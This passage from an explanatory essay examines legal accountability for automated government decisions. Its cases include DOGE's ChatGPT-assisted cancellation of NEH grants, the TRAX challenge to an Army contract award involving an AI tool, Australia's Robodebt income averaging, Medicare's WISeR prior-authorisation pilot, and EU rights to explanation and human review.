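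The grant recipients had also claimed under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging careless agency decisions, that cancelling grants in bulk without considering them individually was arbitrary. McMahon did not decide this claim because the other grounds were enough. The ruling therefore doesn't establish how thoroughly officials must check a chatbot's work, although International Business Times UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* describes it as setting a standard for how much human oversight the law requires.

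On 7 May 2026 McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. She also barred it from reallocating the more than $100 million involved, according to *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), an article by the law firm Feldesman. Recipients who need an order to pay a specific sum may have to bring a separate case in another court. International Business Times UK reported that it was unclear immediately after the ruling whether the government would appeal.

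### An AI test on real bids

The second case concerned a $449 million contract for support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Army awarded the contract to Southwest Range Services, and a rival bidder, TRAX International, objected. In such a competition, an evaluation board lists each bid's strengths and weaknesses, and a senior official called the source selection authority chooses the winner.

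The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputes over federal contracts, denied TRAX's protest in May 2026. It accepted that the Army had wrongly recorded a weakness in TRAX's bid, but called this a "harmless error" that had not hurt the company's chances, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026). TRAX then sued in the US Court of Federal Claims, arguing that the weakness looked like "a classic AI hallucination" because it referred to things that were not in the bid.

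According to an account of the court's decision in the National Law Review, an analyst for the Army was assigned to test an AI platform called FAST TRACK for use in future competitions, and tried it on three bids in the current one. The government first told the court that the evaluation board had seen only one of the reports and had found it "not useable". Later statements revealed that the reports on TRAX and Southwest had gone to the contracting officer and two members of the board.

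The government wanted to keep the reports out of the administrative record, the set of documents on which a court reviews an agency's decision. The court included them for three reasons:

1. They assessed the actual bids, so they were relevant to TRAX's claim that AI had introduced errors.
2. The analyst had probably produced them while the evaluation was still going on. The government said they came afterwards, but one report overlapped so much with the board's final evaluation that the court doubted it.
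3. Decision-makers had seen them. The whole board had met to view one report, and the contracting officer and two board members had received the other two.

Because the reports were in the record, the court could compare them with the Army's own evaluations. Several passages in the Army's evaluation of the third company were nearly identical, sentence for sentence, to the AI's report. For TRAX and Southwest the overlap was minimal, and TRAX could not link any error in the challenged findings to the AI. According to a second article in the National Law Review, the court held in September 2026 that "more is needed" to establish improper reliance. It also refused to treat the possible use of AI as a reason to give the Army's findings less deference.

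### Considering and relying

An official considers a recommendation when she takes it in while making the decision. She relies on it only if it determines or changes her decision. The TRAX court would add the reports to the record only if officials had considered them, and it required much more before it would overturn the award. McMahon had used a similar standard for the NEH's files, which had to include everything that decision-makers had "directly or indirectly considered".

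Suppose a board member reads in an AI report that a bidder has too few engineers for night-time missile tests. She checks the staffing plan, finds enough engineers and drops the point. She has considered the report without relying on it. If the report had alerted her to a real shortage she had missed, she would have relied on it, and the evaluation would have been better. The bidder has a strong complaint only if the report is wrong and she copies the mistake into the evaluation. Even then, GAO's decision shows that a protest can fail if the mistake made no difference to the bidder's chances.

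The lower standard for the record makes sense because an agency would otherwise control which evidence could be used against it. If the Army had needed to disclose only the reports it admitted relying on, it would have disclosed none, and nobody outside the Army would have seen the near-identical passages.

### What each challenger could prove

The grant recipients had Fox's question to ChatGPT, its answers and sworn testimony from the officials as evidence. Ascher calls such a "smoking gun" extremely rare in constitutional cases. Officials who sort grants by hand can keep their motives private, but Fox had to tell ChatGPT what to look for, and it returned a written reason for every grant.

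The challengers might well have won without the ChatGPT evidence. Fox's keyword searches were evidence of the same motive, as was a post in which DOGE's official account promised future grants to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". DOGE's lack of legal power did not depend on its use of ChatGPT.

TRAX had a harder case to make. Searching for grants that express a disfavoured view in order to cancel them is unlawful whatever the AI answers, but asking an AI to assess a bid is not. Federal News Network notes that no federal acquisition rule specifically covers the use of AI in evaluating bids. TRAX therefore had to show that the AI's answers were flawed and that the flaws had affected the Army's findings. The weakness that GAO called an error shows that there was a mistake in the evaluation, but it doesn't establish that AI caused it, because human evaluators also misread bids.

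The near-identical passages could not fill this gap because they concerned a different company. They are good evidence that somebody copied text, but they don't show whether the board checked it first. The minimal overlap in TRAX's own evaluation also doesn't prove that the AI had no influence on it, since an evaluator can take an idea from a report and put it in her own words.

An agency could avoid this problem as judge-advisor experiments do, by saving each evaluator's findings before anyone opens the AI's report. This would also protect a careful agency, because its evaluators could prove they had found a weakness themselves.

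In August one lawyer, Ira Rushing, told Federal News Network that agencies now had to prove that a human had "meaningfully reviewed" whatever AI produced. The September decision instead left TRAX to prove that AI had caused a problem. Companies may do better by challenging an evaluation for lacking an explanation, whether or not AI wrote it. In January 2026 the same court stopped another Army order because the technical evaluation did not explain enough for a judge to review it (Perry, 2026, *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*), so nobody had to prove anything about AI.

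Companies also have to find out that an agency used AI. In Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026), an industry lawyer expects more protests of this kind but warns that companies may struggle to support them when an agency has not declared its AI use "high-impact". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *COFC* (2022) explains that GAO typically gives protesters a more limited record than the court does. A company that can't afford a second challenge may therefore never see an AI report on its bid. Alan Chvotkin, another lawyer quoted by Federal News Network, wants agencies to announce in advance whether and where they will use AI.

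Even in court, TRAX relied on the government's account of what had happened, and the government's first account was incomplete. On 5 October 2026, after TRAX had lost, the court ordered the government to provide more information about its declarations.

### Would human review have helped?

Lawmakers often respond to cases like these by requiring a person to review what the AI produces. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are among the states including human review in the rules they are developing for public agencies. Federal contracting rules already require the source selection authority to use "independent judgment", though they don't specify how that applies to AI.

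There is a good case for such requirements. A person who knows the field can catch mistakes before they harm anybody, as McDonald's comments on the flap books suggest. Review also makes an official responsible for explaining the decision to the public. Ascher would go further and limit agencies' use of chatbots to work that accountable officials can meaningfully check. By that standard, a chatbot could suggest weaknesses in a draft regulation, since an expert can judge each suggestion, but it would be unsuitable for tasks where nobody can tell whether its output is reliable.

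The main objection is that a reviewer who lacks time, information or authority changes little. The NEH had people involved at every stage. Fox and Cavanaugh had the power to keep any grant, but they didn't know the field and read only the short descriptions. McDonald could see that some explanations made no sense, but nobody had told him where they came from, and DOGE overruled him. McMahon called his name on the letters a "fig leaf".

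The Army's procedure could fail in a similar way. TRAX alleged that the source selection authority had simply adopted the evaluation board's findings. An official who does that may approve AI-written sentences without having used AI themselves.

Spatola adds that reviewers can get worse at reviewing over time. In his research, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and then found it harder to notice even obvious errors. This is consistent with the overreliance experiments described earlier. He warns that human oversight can become "procedural theater", in which a person is present but hardly scrutinises anything.

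These are strong arguments against accepting a signature as proof of review, but they don't show that review is useless. With the power to decide, McDonald could have saved the flap books and the Holocaust education programme, but he probably would not have prevented the constitutional violation. In his email, he objected to cancelling grants with no DEI component but didn't question whether the government could cancel the others for their viewpoint. A reviewer whose job is to check labels will usually accept the purpose of the labelling, so before the work begins, somebody also has to ask whether the agency may use that criterion.

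Agencies can test whether their reviewers are paying attention. Spatola recommends checking whether staff still notice a system's failures after they have used it for a while, and an agency could do this by adding a few labels that it knows are wrong. It could also check a random sample of labels in depth. If one label in ten is wrong, a sample of 50 will contain at least one wrong label more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Finding an error would give the agency reason to distrust the labels outside the sample, but it wouldn't correct them.

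Reviewing every grant reduces the time that AI saves. At ten minutes each, the 1,477 grants would have taken about 246 hours, or three weeks of full-time work for two people. Fox and Cavanaugh first met with the NEH's leaders on 12 March and sent most of the termination letters three weeks later.

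## People who appeal automated benefit decisions

The scholarly associations and the Army bidder that went to court had lawyers and large sums at stake. Someone who loses a welfare payment, or approval for a medical procedure, often has neither. Most such people can realistically contest the decision only by appealing within the benefits system. The Australian government lost many such appeals over its Robodebt scheme but kept the scheme running for years. Medicare, the American public health insurance mainly for people over 65, began a pilot in January 2026 in which private companies use AI to help decide which treatments to refuse.

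### How averaging produced false debts

Robodebt used simple automation, not machine learning. Australia's Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the financial regulator APRA's summary of the later public inquiry. The program compared the earnings people had reported to the department with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match, it could spread the yearly income evenly over the year and recalculate the benefit.

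This goes wrong because the benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose, in simplified form, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A woman is out of work for the first half of the year and correctly receives 13 full payments. She then leaves benefits for a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, and earns $26,000 by the end of the year. The program divides this by 26 and assumes that she earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. It calculates that each payment should have been:

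500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $75

She seems to have received $425 too much 13 times, which makes a debt of $5,525. In fact she owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits don't have it. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that the method works particularly badly for students because the tax year and academic year don't coincide.

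Before Robodebt, a mismatch gave staff a reason to investigate, for example by asking an employer for payroll records. Under the scheme, the recipient had to disprove the department's claim. The department asked her to explain the mismatch and used the average if she couldn't prove her real earnings. She might need payslips that were several years old, from an employer that had since closed. The department also used the average if she didn't reply, even if the letter had gone to an old address.

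The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about $2,000 each. That is a lot for somebody on benefits but too little to pay for a lawsuit.

### Why successful appeals did not stop the scheme

A recipient could ask the department for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could re-examine the facts and replace the decision. From 2016 its members questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of rulings, according to a minister's statement in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The minister's party had opposed the scheme, but the inquiry's findings support him on this point. Tribunal members reasoned that an average doesn't show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, so it couldn't establish a debt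 by itself. They set such debts aside and told the department to use actual earnings.

Such a ruling would have cancelled the $5,525 for the woman in the example but wouldn't have helped anyone else, because the tribunal's first tier settled only individual cases and didn't publish its decisions. The department could have appealed to the second tier, which would have made the cases public, but it did not. The Canberra Times quotes the inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and carried on averaging.

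Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of internal reviews, admitted to the robodebt inquiry that she had never read a key 2017 tribunal ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). A recipient who asked for an internal review could therefore be given an argument that the tribunal had already rejected.

Losing appeals also cost the department little. If 1,000 people each have a false debt of $2,000, and 20 of them appeal and win, the department gives up $40,000 and can still collect $1.96 million. People who win also have no more reason to take the matter further. After Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court, the department dropped its claim against her in 2019, so the court had no debt to rule on. Deanna Amato's case got further, and that November the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts based on averaging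 alone. A $1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the checks that might have ended the scheme but "did not or could not". In a passage reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), it calls the tribunal and several watchdogs ineffective and describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. A better appeal system might not have been enough against officials who concealed what they knew. But published rulings would have made concealment much harder, because any welfare lawyer could have cited the first ruling in the next case.

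### What Medicare's AI recommends

The government-run part of Medicare seldom requires doctors to ask permission before treating a patient. The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) program introduces this requirement in six states for more than a dozen services, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. In each state, one private company reviews the requests for CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

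A doctor sends the patient's records to the company, which uses software and clinical staff to check them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS aims for automatic approval "wherever possible", according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A licensed clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, so an unfavourable result from the AI is only a recommendation. Virtix Health, the company that covers Washington State, promises on its *WISeR Model* page that this clinician is always a board-certified physician.

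CMS says WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers. The agency chose services with a history of fraud or overuse, some of which can cause pain, bleeding or infection in patients who never needed them, and left out emergency care. It also audits the companies' decisions.

The most disputed feature is how the companies earn money. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives this formula for a refusal:

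payment = average cost of the service × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality score

The discount removes savings that Medicare was already making before WISeR. For a $4,000 service with a 10% discount, the company earns $900 if its quality score is 100% and $810 if it is 90%, the lowest possible score. The company loses the entire payment if the doctor applies again within 120 days and succeeds, or if somebody wins an appeal.

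CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents this as a safeguard against wrongful refusals, but it works only for refusals that somebody contests. If a company wrongly refuses 100 requests and doctors get 30 of them reversed, it keeps its payment for the other 70. The companies have other reasons to be careful, since they pay for processing repeat requests and CMS can withhold money or expel them from the pilot.

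### Contesting a refusal

The company must send the doctor a detailed explanation, with a copy to the patient. The doctor can then resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a company clinician who specialises in the condition. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.

A formal Medicare appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. Before starting, the doctor must warn the patient that Medicare isn't expected to pay. If neither the patient nor the hospital can risk the bill, the treatment doesn't happen and there is no claim to appeal. The patient then depends on the doctor's willingness to try again with the company that first refused.

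In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, Fu reports that a urology resident in Washington State has seen several patients refused nerve stimulators for incontinence. The resident says that overturning a refusal can take weeks.

### What the records and figures show

Much of the public evidence about WISeR comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. In September 2026, EFF reported that the records it obtained show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. These figures don't show how many refusals were wrong. A company may refuse a request because of faulty paperwork, and the doctor may later succeed with a corrected request.

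*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies. CMS learned in February that Zyter, the Arizona company, had sent no decision letters. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting decision letters, and doctors in Washington had received letters that were blank or incomplete. A doctor who doesn't know why a company refused her request can only guess what to add when she contests the refusal. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews. Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not establish that anybody lost necessary care.

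The Government Accountability Office's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concludes that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance and left coverage unchanged. GAO responded that the notice gave decisions to companies that used new technology and had a financial interest in refusing claims, which could change the outcome of claims even under the same coverage rules. It did not find that the companies had decided any claims wrongly. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal the programme.

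None of these records gives the share of refusals that doctors or patients got reversed. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests succeeded at the first attempt, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the pilot. The best comparison comes from private insurers, which have used prior approval for years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026), five large insurers refused more than 10% of standard requests in most of their government-backed plans in 2025, and the few patients who appealed won about half of their appeals.

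We can infer little from such a success rate about the refusals that nobody contests. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 requests, ten patients appeal and five win. If the appeals were decided correctly, the number of wrong refusals could be anything from 5 to 95. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but so are people with persistent doctors. The Los Angeles Times also describes a woman with bile duct cancer who finally got a liver transplant approved with help from a company that uses AI to draft appeal letters. If such tools become common, more appeals will come from people who would otherwise have given up.

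Some patients have no refusal to appeal. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study of the pilot's first six months, which found that use of steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the WISeR states compared with the rest of the country, and use of the other services by 19.5%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Part of the fall may come from doctors who stopped offering a procedure because they expected a refusal or a long wait.

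### European rights to human review and explanation

Under Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person explicitly consents to it or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, they can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A benefits agency would normally rely on the third exception, where the person's protection depends on the safeguards in the authorising law.

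The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having a person sign off on the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to hold to account, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would say it hadn't decided anything.

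The SCHUFA case concerned a loan, but the same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency. A court could then not decide from a clinician's signature alone whether a refusal like WISeR's was automated, and would have to ask how far clinicians rely on the software. That is hard to prove, because clinicians might also confirm nearly every proposed refusal if the software were accurate. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics of WISeR suspect automation bias. Recording the clinicians' own findings before they see the software's recommendation, as the Army could have done with its evaluators, would help to show how much they rely on it.

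In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her data the assessment had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her only a formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. An explanation of this kind would have exposed Robodebt's error at once, because someone who had earned $26,000 would have learned that they would owe nothing if that income were counted only in the fortnights when they earned it.

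Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only fully automated decisions, it applies even when a human makes the final decision, but it doesn't entitle anybody to a new decision. It probably wouldn't have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

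Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as benefits to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it appears to have kept its original date. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk seem to have been postponed too, so an agency could argue that nobody can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

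### What an appeal needs

For an appeal to work, the person has to know that a decision was made and how to contest it. She needs reasons specific enough to answer. The reviewer must be free to depart from the program's output and able to change the result while it still matters to her. When a ruling exposes a general fault, the people who run the program have to learn of it, or everyone else it affects will have to appeal too.

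| | Robodebt | WISeR |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter asked for an explanation, and silence could create a debt | Required for doctor and patient, but some letters came late, blank or not at all |
| Reasons | The averaging was hard for recipients to recognise | A detailed explanation is required, though not of the AI's part in it |
| Power to change the result | An independent tribunal could set the debt aside | The same company before treatment, a formal appeal only afterwards |
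| Route back to the system | None that worked before the Federal Court case | Audits, and lost payment after a reversal |

Robodebt did best on the third condition, where WISeR is weakest. A Robodebt recipient who reached the tribunal got an independent decision on the whole debt. Under WISeR, a patient who needs an injection has to persuade the company that refused it or find somebody to take the financial risk. Allowing a formal appeal before treatment would fix this, but only if the answer came within days.

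WISeR's rules on explaining refusals are much better than Robodebt's, provided the companies follow them. The missing information about the AI may not matter much to a doctor, who mainly needs to know which document or test result would change the decision. It matters more for correcting the system, because a software fault found through one appeal may have affected hundreds of other files. Taking back the company's payment gives it a reason to look for the cause, but CMS's guide sets out no procedure for reopening similar refusals.

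Australia has tried to fix the process through which individual rulings lead to changes across the benefits system. The Royal Commission recommended that departments identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal questions, and that the tribunal have a system for publishing social security decisions. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. In *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, its response to the report, Community Legal Centres Australia objected that even after the scheme ended, debt letters still gave little information about how a debt had arisen, and some decisions to suspend payments were still automated.

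Even a good appeal system reviews only the decisions that people contest. A random check, like the one suggested for the NEH's labels, could cover the other refusals. CMS already audits the WISeR companies, so it could publish how many uncontested refusals its auditors would have approved.
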